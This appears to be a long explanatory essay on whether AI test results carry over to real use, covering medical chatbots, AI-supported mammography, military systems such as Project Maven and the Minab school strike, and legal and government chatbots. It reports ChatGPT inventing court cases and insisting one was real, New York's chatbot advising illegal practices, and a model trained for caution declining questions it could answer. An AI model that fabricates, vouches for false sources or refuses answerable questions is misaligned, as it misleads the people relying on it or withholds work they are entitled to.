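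Examination scores did not predict these failures. A model could score above 80% on MedQA questions about the same conditions when fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than real people did, and their results poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult.

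Nobody in the study was actually ill, and people may describe their own pain more carefully than an imaginary patient's. The models are also old, and Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better ones would narrow the gap. The conversations also didn't cause all the errors. The models chose the wrong course of action more than 40% of the time even when they were given all the facts.

A health version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, had trouble with that decision too. Researchers at Mount Sinai soon tested it on written cases and reported in Nature Medicine that it recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies, although it handled textbook ones such as stroke correctly.

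Even people with medical training can fail to make good use of a model's advice. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

### DeepSeek and the trials that followed

Chinese hospitals adopted language models before much evidence from patients was available. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 for anyone to download, so a hospital could run it cheaply on its own computers and keep patients' data in-house. By early March, at least 300 hospitals in China were using DeepSeek's models for diagnosis or to support medical decisions, according to a commentary in the medical journal JAMA. Dian Zeng and colleagues, who wrote the commentary, asked whether this was "too fast, too soon" and warned that the models could produce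 plausible but false answers.

Much of the published evidence consisted of benchmark scores. Two comparisons appeared in Nature Medicine in April, after many hospitals had started using the models. In one, DeepSeek's R1 answered 92% of American medical licensing questions correctly, against 95% for OpenAI's o1. In the other, DeepSeek's models did about as well as leading commercial ones on 125 written patient cases. These results were good reasons to try the models in a hospital under supervision, but they could not show how busy Chinese doctors would use the answers.

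Trials in working clinics have since produced some good results. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on 39,849 patient visits. Some clinicians had an AI assistant that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. They made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. Clinicians made full use of the assistant only after Penda coached them to act on its warnings. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they reported feeling better afterwards.

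In January 2026, researchers in China published a randomized trial of PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a hospital specialist and writes a summary for the doctor. The trial involved about 2,000 patients and 111 specialists. Consultations were 29% shorter with PreA, and the specialists thought it improved the coordination of care.

PreA and the Nairobi assistant had a narrower job than the chatbots in Bean and colleagues' study, because a clinician saw the output and made the decision. Their success is therefore weak evidence about whether patients can safely use a chatbot on their own. Shorter consultations and fewer errors in the notes also don't show that patients' health improved, which would take larger and longer trials to measure.

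### Breast screening in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram, but radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could reduce their work without missing more cancers. According to Lund University, the AI program gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

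The researchers checked safety before the trial was complete. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, but the researchers were checking that AI had not reduced detection. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives later figures of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, with a 44% reduction in reading work.

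Some cancers would never have caused any trouble, so finding more cancers does not by itself prove that screening has improved. The trial's main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which screening misses and which come to light before the next round or within two years. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, which reported the results for all 105,934 women except 19 whom they excluded. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88.

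The researchers set out to show that AI was not much worse than ordinary screening, and decided in advance that a 20% increase in interval cancers would be too much. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, narrowly excluding a 20% increase. The trial therefore met its goal, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

Screening with AI also found a larger share of the cancers, about 80.5% compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening. The 80.5% is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total including interval cancers, or 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, meaning that 98.5% of women without cancer got a clear result.

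The higher detection rate is hard to interpret, however. AI helped radiologists find 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some might have grown until the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel considers a benefit likely because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but only longer follow-up can show how many of these women benefited from earlier treatment.

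MASAI tested one program in one country's screening system. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is usually no second reader to replace. Results from Germany, which also uses two readers, are encouraging. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered more than 460,000 women at 12 sites, and radiologists who used AI found about 18% more cancers without recalling more women for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use AI, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomized one, but they were working in routine national screening.

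## What have military AI trials been used to justify?

Swedish researchers could test their screening program on the population it would later serve. Armed forces can rarely do the same before a war, because even a large exercise has no real enemy and leaves out most of the civilians. American officials have still used AI trials to justify decisions ranging from another round of research to the choice of software for selecting targets in Iran.

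### The Strategic Computing programme

In October 1983, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* proposed a computing programme that would cost about $600 million over its first five years. It cited recent successes as support, including expert systems that matched capable people at analysing situations. It promised three military applications: a vehicle that could drive itself on reconnaissance, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle-management system for naval commanders.

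The planners estimated the vehicle's computing needs by scaling up from laboratory experiments. Existing expert systems applied 50 to 100 rules a second, and the vehicle would need 7,000. Its vision system would need a computer at least 250 times faster than the most powerful conventional machines of the day. DARPA knew that performance could change unexpectedly between the laboratory and a real system, and it chose applications partly to see what would happen at a realistic scale.

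The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeler with a video camera and a laser scanner. The table compares the vehicle's results with the DARPA schedule in the National Academies' *Historical Perspective*. The 1986 results come from *Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle*, a paper by the vehicle's builders, Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues.

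| Terrain and year | Planned | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Road, 1985 | Up to 10 km/h | About 3 km/h over 1 km in May |
| Road, 1986 | Avoiding fixed obstacles about 100 m apart | 4.5 km at up to 10 km/h in June; steering around obstacles in October, and up to 20 km/h on a clear stretch |
| Open country, 1987 | Up to 5 km/h | 3.5 to 5 km/h |
| Road, 1990 | Up to 80 km/h | None, as DARPA had cancelled the project in 1988 |

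The vehicle was therefore not far behind schedule on speed, but it reached those speeds only under narrow conditions. Turk and colleagues noticed that the pavement at the test site looked bluish and the dirt beside it reddish, so their program found the road by subtracting the blue part of the picture from the red. The best settings changed with the weather, the season and the camera, and dirt on the road could still cause mistakes. In open country, the team chose routes free of obstacles under two or three feet high, which the vehicle could not detect. Even so, it completed only about 75% of its runs. The National Academies warned against treating these speeds as a guide to how the vehicle would perform on unknown terrain.

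The Good Science Project's history of the programme describes how demonstrations came to dominate the work. DARPA invited the press and kept adding events, and Martin Marietta sometimes spent six months preparing for one. An obstacle-avoidance program for one demonstration worked on the road used for the event but failed in a car park. Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon complained that the project was "too much demo-driven", because engineers were looking for existing techniques that would get them through the next event. The Army, the intended customer, had never asked for a robotic vehicle. DARPA dropped the milestones in late 1987 and cancelled the project in April 1988, but kept supporting Carnegie Mellon's NavLab, which had no yearly speed targets.

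### The Pilot's Associate and the fleet headquarters

The Pilot's Associate had a more eager customer in the Air Force. In March 1988, Lockheed demonstrated it in a cockpit simulation, where it diagnosed a stuck fuel valve, revised the mission plan and advised the pilot on evading an attack. It needed 180 minutes to do the computing for a 30-minute flight. This didn't surprise the planners, who expected faster computers, and the Air Force hoped to have a version ready for aircraft within three years.

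Faster computers did arrive, but the project ended around 1991 without a product for the cockpit. According to the Good Science Project, the software could not reliably recognize certain manoeuvres or predict where they would leave the aircraft. The parts had worked together in a simulation of a prepared mission, but the uncertainty of a real fight was much harder to handle than the developers had expected.

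The Navy's battle-management project did better. Its developers set up a test room at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor and fed it the same data as the headquarters, but kept it separate so mistakes could not affect real ships. Experienced naval staff used the system and told the developers what to change. The developers installed the first expert system in June 1986, and it was soon helping to monitor ships in the Pacific. By 1987, the project had cut some planning tasks from 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes.

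Testing the system in the test room was effectively a field trial, so the Navy had to infer little about how it would perform in use. Staff planning where ships should go also had time to check the system's answers, which a fighter pilot would not have had.

### The Patriot in Iraq

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army used the Patriot air-defence system to protect troops and cities from ballistic missiles. The Patriot tracked objects by radar, classified them using software rules and could launch interceptors largely automatically. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths.

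Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. The U.S. Army acknowledged both losses. The system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's operating rules and software were poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq. The Army had trained operators to trust the software, which makes sense in a heavy missile attack, when most incoming objects are hostile and there is little time to think. In Iraq, Patriots engaged nine missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With so few real targets, even very rare misclassifications could kill friendly crews.

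The change in base rate was one of several causes. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and the links between Patriot batteries and other radars were weak. Operational tests, in which ordinary service members use a weapon under realistic combat conditions, can reveal such problems. But the Army had only one flight simulator for its test of the upgraded Patriot, so only one battery could take part at a time.

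But better testing alone would not have been enough. Many training exercises had already exposed the fault in the identification system, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The board recommended giving operators more control over the Patriot's decisions. That would suit a sky full of friendly aircraft but could be dangerous in the heavy attack the Army had prepared for.

### From a simulated dogfight to real aircraft

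DARPA took a more gradual approach with air-combat software. In August 2020, its AlphaDogfight Trials ended with a program from Heron Systems, a small company, beating an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated duels. Both sides flew F-16s and could use only guns. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position and its motion, while the pilot had to look around through a virtual-reality headset. The program also made head-on gun attacks, which American pilots must avoid in training because of the risk of collision.

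The result was strong evidence that software with perfect information could outmanoeuvre a skilled pilot, but weak evidence of how it would perform in combat, where pilots usually fire missiles from long range at opponents they cannot see clearly. In September 2020, Mark Esper, then secretary of defense, used the result to justify another test, announcing that AI would fly against a human pilot in real aircraft by 2024.

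The test aircraft was the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board who could take control. In December 2022, AI software flew it against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. These flights tested whether the software could control a real aircraft, and the team found some differences from the simulator. Over 21 flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight software. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a real, piloted F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. This time, the software had to follow the safety rules for training.

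The safety pilots did not need to take over during the dogfights. The Air Force did not publish the score, so the result cannot be compared with the 5–0. The X-62A also had no radar, so the flights could not test whether the software would find an opponent with its own sensors.

Later trials have tested other parts of the job. In 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing let AI fly a Gripen fighter in long-range engagements, while the software signaled to a pilot on board when to fire. The US Air Force next plans to have a class of uncrewed jets accompany its fighters. Prototypes from General Atomics and Anduril first flew in August and October 2025, in tests of basic flight. In February 2026, General Atomics flew its drone with separate mission software that carried out commands from an operator on the ground. Shield AI, which bought Heron Systems in 2021, supplies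 mission software for Anduril's drone.

Each of these trials added a few new conditions, so engineers could usually tell what caused a problem. None involved enemy jamming or a decision to kill someone. They support further tests, including tests with real weapons at a range, but they cannot show how well a drone would distinguish targets in a war.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. Google worked on it until its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took a leading role. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on one screen. A 2024 contract extended it to thousands of users at five major military commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

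Figures on Maven's accuracy are scarce. In 2024, Bloomberg's Katrina Manson published some from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had tested Maven in many exercises. Soldiers correctly identified tanks 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. In snow, which changes how vehicles and terrain look from above, Maven's accuracy dropped to about 30% or less. The algorithms have probably improved since then.

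Another Air Force program shows why a commander would want to know about such changes in advance. It did well at finding a single missile from an oblique angle, but its accuracy was only about 25% when engineers gave it pictures of several missiles from nearly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said in 2021 that the program still gave its answers a confidence of 90%. An officer who relied on that figure would not have known that the accuracy had dropped.

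Correctly detecting an object can also lead to a tragic mistake. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, recounts that the attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected Barakat's claim. If his claim is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, as it was built to do, but the detection gave the commander little information about who was inside.

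Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Civilian harm rose afterwards, and Shabibi found no evidence for the claim that Maven reduced it. This does not show that Maven caused the increase, because President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year and the military still keeps secret which strikes used Maven. According to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), Palantir now emphasizes protecting civilians. To support the claim that Maven protects civilians, researchers would need to compare strikes that used it with similar ones that did not.

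### Iran and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, their forces struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", which gives it long-term status and more secure funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes.

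By then, Maven included Claude, a language model from Anthropic. The Washington Post reported in March that, during planning, the combined system had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, confirmed that the command used AI tools to sift through large amounts of data "in seconds" (also covered in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*, 2026). Cooper said people made the final decisions about what to strike.

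On the first day, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab, according to the Associated Press (2026). Published estimates put the number of dead at about 150 to 180, including at least 123 children.

Journalists have reconstructed much of what went wrong, mostly from anonymous officials. The building had once belonged to a military base but was fenced off from it at some point between 2013 and 2016. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target in the data it sent to Central Command. An intelligence analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main target database.

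That last detail comes from Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarized in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Bloomberg's sources also said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence. CNN's sources gave a somewhat different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to recheck old intelligence, but officials bypassed them for "expediency". Maven and that platform may be separate systems, so both accounts may be true.

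It is not publicly known whether Maven or Claude proposed the school as a target, or whether any AI system changed its priority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part Claude had played (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). The headline of the newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) mentions only AI as a cause, but the text also lists old satellite pictures, faulty intelligence and staff cuts. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September.

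If Bloomberg's account is right, staff assumed that a system good at combining data would also detect errors in the data. Army exercises had given good evidence of Maven's speed. But the organizers of an exercise usually place the targets themselves, so it can't show much about how the system handles a target list that is ten years out of date.

### Thirty days to adopt a new model

In January 2026, the Pentagon issued a strategy for becoming an "AI first" fighting force. The Pentagon told officials to make the newest commercial models available within 30 days of their public release. It also called for models without suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress.

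Developers normally publish benchmark results the day they release a model. A month may be enough to check a new model's security and try it on office work, but it is very short for an operational test of a targeting system, especially if the next model arrives before the test is over. Results for an older model are useful evidence, but a new one may make different mistakes. The strategy openly accepted some of this danger, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

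### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had allowed the military to use Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and other work, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. In February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, demanded that the company allow all lawful uses.

Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defence and offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable. His argument was partly about transfer, since Claude's success at analysis, where people could review its output, did not show that it could safely choose whom to kill. He objected to mass surveillance on grounds of civil liberties rather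 than reliability.

Pentagon officials said they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement. They objected to a private company having a veto over lawful operations, which they thought elected leaders and military commanders should control. They could also point to the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which requires realistic testing and appropriate human judgement over the use of force. A commander has good reason to worry that a supplier might withdraw a tool during a war. But a promise to obey the law does not make a model more accurate, and Anthropic knew its model's weaknesses better than most customers did.

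On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon up to six months to replace them, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. The attack on Iran began the next day, with Claude still in use. *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban* (Prior, 2026) reported that in August a federal judge permanently blocked the supply-chain label, ruling that it was illegal and had no basis. The ruling concerned the government's treatment of Anthropic and did not settle whether Claude was reliable enough for any particular weapon.

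Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no effect on operations. Palantir sells the platform, and Sankar published no comparison of the old and new models. Staff might quickly notice a model that is slow or often unavailable, but an occasional error in a list of thousands of targets is much harder to see.

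### The case for speed

Officials have argued for decades that waiting has its own dangers. DARPA's 1983 plan described a radar that lost track of four attacking aircraft when they arrived together and suddenly split up. Engineers needed several days to write, test and deliver new software, even in an emergency. The plan also noted that a defence against nuclear missiles might have to rely almost completely on automation, because people could not react in time.

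Maven can save a great deal of work. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found in 2024 that about 20 people using it in exercises could match a targeting team of about 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Smaller teams are cheaper and harder for an enemy to find. In principle, they could also spend the time they save on checking targets.

In Ukraine, the evidence comes from combat. Russian jamming often cuts Ukrainian drones off from their pilots near the target, so developers have added software that guides the drone the rest of the way after a pilot has chosen the target. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, Kateryna Bondar estimated that this raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. The estimate relies heavily on people who make or use the drones, but they could see the results against real jamming. Ukraine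 also had little to gain from a long trial elsewhere, because the drones were meant for the front and Russian tactics would have changed before the trial ended.

These arguments are strongest when an enemy determines how quickly forces must act. A Patriot crew may have seconds to respond to a missile, but the building in Minab had stood for years, and the United States chose when to attack. Rechecking that building would have delayed the campaign only slightly, although rechecking every old entry among thousands of targets would have required many analysts or more preparation time.

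Striking faster may not help win a war either. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Former officials said the AI systems had largely performed as programmed, but the number of targets hit was a poor measure of whether the campaign was working.

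### Fewer people to check

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational tests of major weapons and reports to Congress. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to drop functions that the law did not require and capped its staff at 46, about half the previous number. He argued that some of the office's work was redundant and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

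GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but left the office with less capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its 2025 list. The remaining staff each had more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. They told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. A suspended support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

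Staff in a shrinking office have an interest in stressing the harm from cuts, and GAO did not name a weapon that had failed because of them. But when a test isn't run, the faults it would have found go unrecorded, so such failures may appear only in combat.

In October, GAO examined the Pentagon's rules for responsible AI, which cover reliability and human control, among other things. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office in charge of the rules had filled three of its ten posts. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staff shortage and define who is responsible for resolving problems.

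GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the rules, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output (EconoTimes, *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, 2026). Ten projects are too few to represent all 378. The ten included weapons that recognize targets (Eisner, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). For those weapons, monitoring may be the only way to learn that snow or a new camera angle has made the software less accurate.

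## What did exam scores and chatbot launches justify in law, government and office work?

The Pentagon could decide which of its programmes received a new model, but when OpenAI put ChatGPT on the web on 30 November 2022, people decided for themselves whether to use it in their work. Some lawyers soon filed court papers citing cases that did not exist. Programmers had much better results, and software is now the clearest example of language models' success carrying over into paid work.

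### A demonstration that anyone could try

The organizers of the 1954 translation demonstration chose every sentence, and Tesla mapped the route for its video in advance. ChatGPT's users, by contrast, typed whatever they liked, so OpenAI could not have prepared answers for all their prompts. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an article about the launch, described members of the AI community testing the chatbot's limits and posting the results on Twitter.

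But people who choose their own questions may not choose informative ones. A VentureBeat reporter who writes songs in her spare time asked ChatGPT whether it knew any antisemitic jokes and how to write a song. The answers pleased her, but they weren't evidence of how the chatbot would handle a tax return. She could also judge a songwriting tip at a glance, but she might not notice a wrong answer about tax.

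ChatGPT also launched without a target domain. It offered the same text box for poems, medical worries and legal briefs, so people could use it in hundreds of domains from the first day. By contrast, Waymo's permits list the places where its cars may drive, and IBM sold Watson for Oncology only for cancer care.

OpenAI (2022) made modest claims for ChatGPT when it launched the chatbot. It called the launch a free research preview, meant to gather feedback and reveal the chatbot's strengths and weaknesses, and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits. It warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but false answers, that rewording a question could change the answer, and that the chatbot usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking.

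OpenAI also explained why the false answers were hard to prevent. Human trainers ranked the model's answers, and the model learned to produce the kind they preferred, but this stage of training had no source of truth to check the answers against. Training for more caution made the model decline questions it could answer correctly. Trainers also wrote sample answers from their own knowledge, and a model that imitates those answers without having that knowledge may be learning to guess.

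In December 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote of ChatGPT that it was "a mistake to be relying on it for anything important right now". On 30 January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, quoted ChatGPT in a ruling on whether an insurer had to cover an autistic child's treatment. He had asked it whether autistic minors were exempt from paying for therapy. He defended the practice as a way to draft rulings faster and said that judges who used it did not stop thinking for themselves.

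### GPT-4 and the bar examination

When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it reported that the model had passed a simulated bar examination, the test for admission to legal practice in American states, with a score around the top 10% of candidates. The model behind the original ChatGPT had scored around the bottom 10%. GPT-4's score was about 298 out of 400, and most states that use this examination require between 260 and 270.

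Two of the four people who wrote the paper *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* worked for Casetext, which had just launched a legal assistant built on GPT-4. In June Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, agreed to buy Casetext for $650 million. Casetext also had customers and its own collection of cases, so the exam result was only part of its appeal.

Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, questioned the claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of test takers. A percentile depends on who else took the test, and this one apparently came from February sittings in Illinois. Many February test takers failed the exam the previous July, and they tend to score lower. Martínez estimated GPT-4's percentile among other groups of test takers.

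| Comparison group | Percentile, whole examination | Percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| People who sat it in July | Below 69th | About 48th |
| People sitting it for the first time | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

GPT-4 still passed by these estimates, provided the essay marks were fair. Martínez doubted they were, because the researchers had not followed the official grading procedure.

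Even a correct percentile would not have shown whether GPT-4 was ready for legal work. The examination gives candidates the facts of each problem and seldom requires them to find a case. Nearly everyone who can pass it can also tell a real case from one they have made up, so the examination does not need to test this, but a law firm cannot assume that a chatbot has the same ability.

### Invented cases in court

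Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. On 1 March 2023, his lawyers filed a document that cited several court decisions in support of his case. Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions. When the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had generated.

Steven Schwartz, who had done the research, told the court he had thought ChatGPT was a kind of "super search engine" and had not known that it could invent cases. When he had asked it whether one of the decisions was real, it answered yes and added that he could find the case on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. In June Castel fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000. Castel wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, and he objected particularly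 that the lawyers had stood by the cases after others questioned them.

GPT-4's exam score could not have persuaded Schwartz, because OpenAI published it two weeks after the filing. He seems to have relied on the quality of the writing instead, since text that discusses a case by name, with a docket number and quotations, normally comes from someone who has looked the case up.

Such filings have continued despite three years of publicity. By the end of 2025, Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, had collected more than 700 court decisions worldwide about AI hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. He said that year that new decisions had gone from about two a week to two or three a day. At that pace, the total would have passed 1,000 by the middle of 2026.

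Many of the people responsible were representing themselves. The count doesn't measure how often legal AI makes mistakes, because nobody knows how many filings used it without trouble or how many fabrications went unnoticed. The count may have risen mainly because more people use chatbots and more judges check for their errors.

### Legal tools advertised as free of hallucination

As a remedy, legal publishers offered tools that search a database of real cases and statutes, then give the relevant passages to a language model, which writes an answer with links to the sources. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Reynolds points out that vendors based such claims on how they had built the tools.

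In *Hallucination-Free?*, Varun Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested the claims by putting more than 200 questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, following a plan they had published in advance. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated the law wrongly or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI research tool on about a third. GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated on 43%.

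Searching a database therefore helped, but the search could still return a case from the wrong state or one that a later court had overruled, and the model could still misread the right case. LexisNexis's slogan could be literally true of its links and still mislead a customer, because a link can lead to a real decision even when the answer beside it is wrong.

Some of the questions contained a false premise. OpenAI's launch post had shown ChatGPT correcting one. When a user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015, it replied that he had died in 1506. Magesh and colleagues asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented in the Supreme Court's decision to legalize same-sex marriage. She had voted with the majority, but Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise and added more false information.

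The researchers deliberately included difficult questions, so 17% does not estimate how often a lawyer would meet an error in ordinary work. The vendors have also changed their products since the 2024 tests. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three newer legal research products and ChatGPT with practising lawyers on about 200 questions. The AI products scored 74% to 78% overall and the lawyers 69%. The largest legal publishers did not take part, so the comparison cannot show whether the tools Magesh and colleagues tested have improved.

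In a randomized experiment, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) gave 127 law students realistic assignments. Students worked considerably faster with AI on most of them, and the quality often improved too. Students who used a model without a legal database handed in more invented material than students without AI, while those whose tool searched real cases handed in about as much. The experiment measured the work after a person had a chance to correct it, which is closer to what a law firm needs to know.

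The newest models make fewer crude mistakes. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found that the remaining weaknesses of Anthropic's latest model were no longer simple errors or hallucinations. Mollick, who writes about AI at work, had early access to the model and was not testing legal research in particular. In November, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced a much harder benchmark in *GDPx*, covering law and ten other fields, on which the best model scored 12%. That score is of little use for judging routine legal work, because the researchers sought tasks at the limit of what models can do.

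### Two government chatbots

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot for business owners on its MyCity website. It used Microsoft's AI service and drew on more than 2,000 of the city's web pages. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was advising people to break the law. The chatbot said that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash, a practice the city had banned in 2020.

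The city had called the launch a pilot, so the business owners asking for advice were also testing the product. Mayor Eric Adams admitted the errors but kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings, saying, "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done". OpenAI had released ChatGPT in much the same way, but New York's chatbot carried the authority of the government that enforced the rules. In January 2026 the next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and announced plans to shut it down.

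The British government was more patient with GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from the government's website. Its digital service tried the chatbot on staff and small groups before inviting about 1,000 members of the public. Nearly 70% of them found the answers useful. But the team decided the answers were not accurate enough for a government site, and noticed that some people overlooked the risk of errors because they trusted GOV.UK. After more work, it widened the trial to as many as 15,000 business users in late 2024. A user survey alone would have supported a launch, because users often could not tell which answers were wrong.

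Around 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months in late 2024 and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial and found that most staff liked the tool, but it found no robust evidence that Copilot had made them more productive.

### Testing AI on an organization's own work

Companies have made bolder claims in their launch posts since 2022. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, it wrote that the model could fill in forms, update customer records and organize a calendar, and cited benchmark results such as a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use.

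Researchers have tried to make such benchmarks more like real jobs. For OpenAI's GDPval, experienced professionals from 44 occupations created tasks based on their own work, and other professionals compare the model's output with a person's. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on GDPval, yet AI's economic effects remained muted. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete whole freelance projects at a quality that a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed only 2.5% of these projects when the index came out, though newer models complete substantially more.

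The two results are less contradictory than they look, because many of the freelance projects involve architecture, animation or audio, while GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, slides and spreadsheets. GDPval tasks also come with instructions and files already prepared, and preparing those is often a large part of office work.

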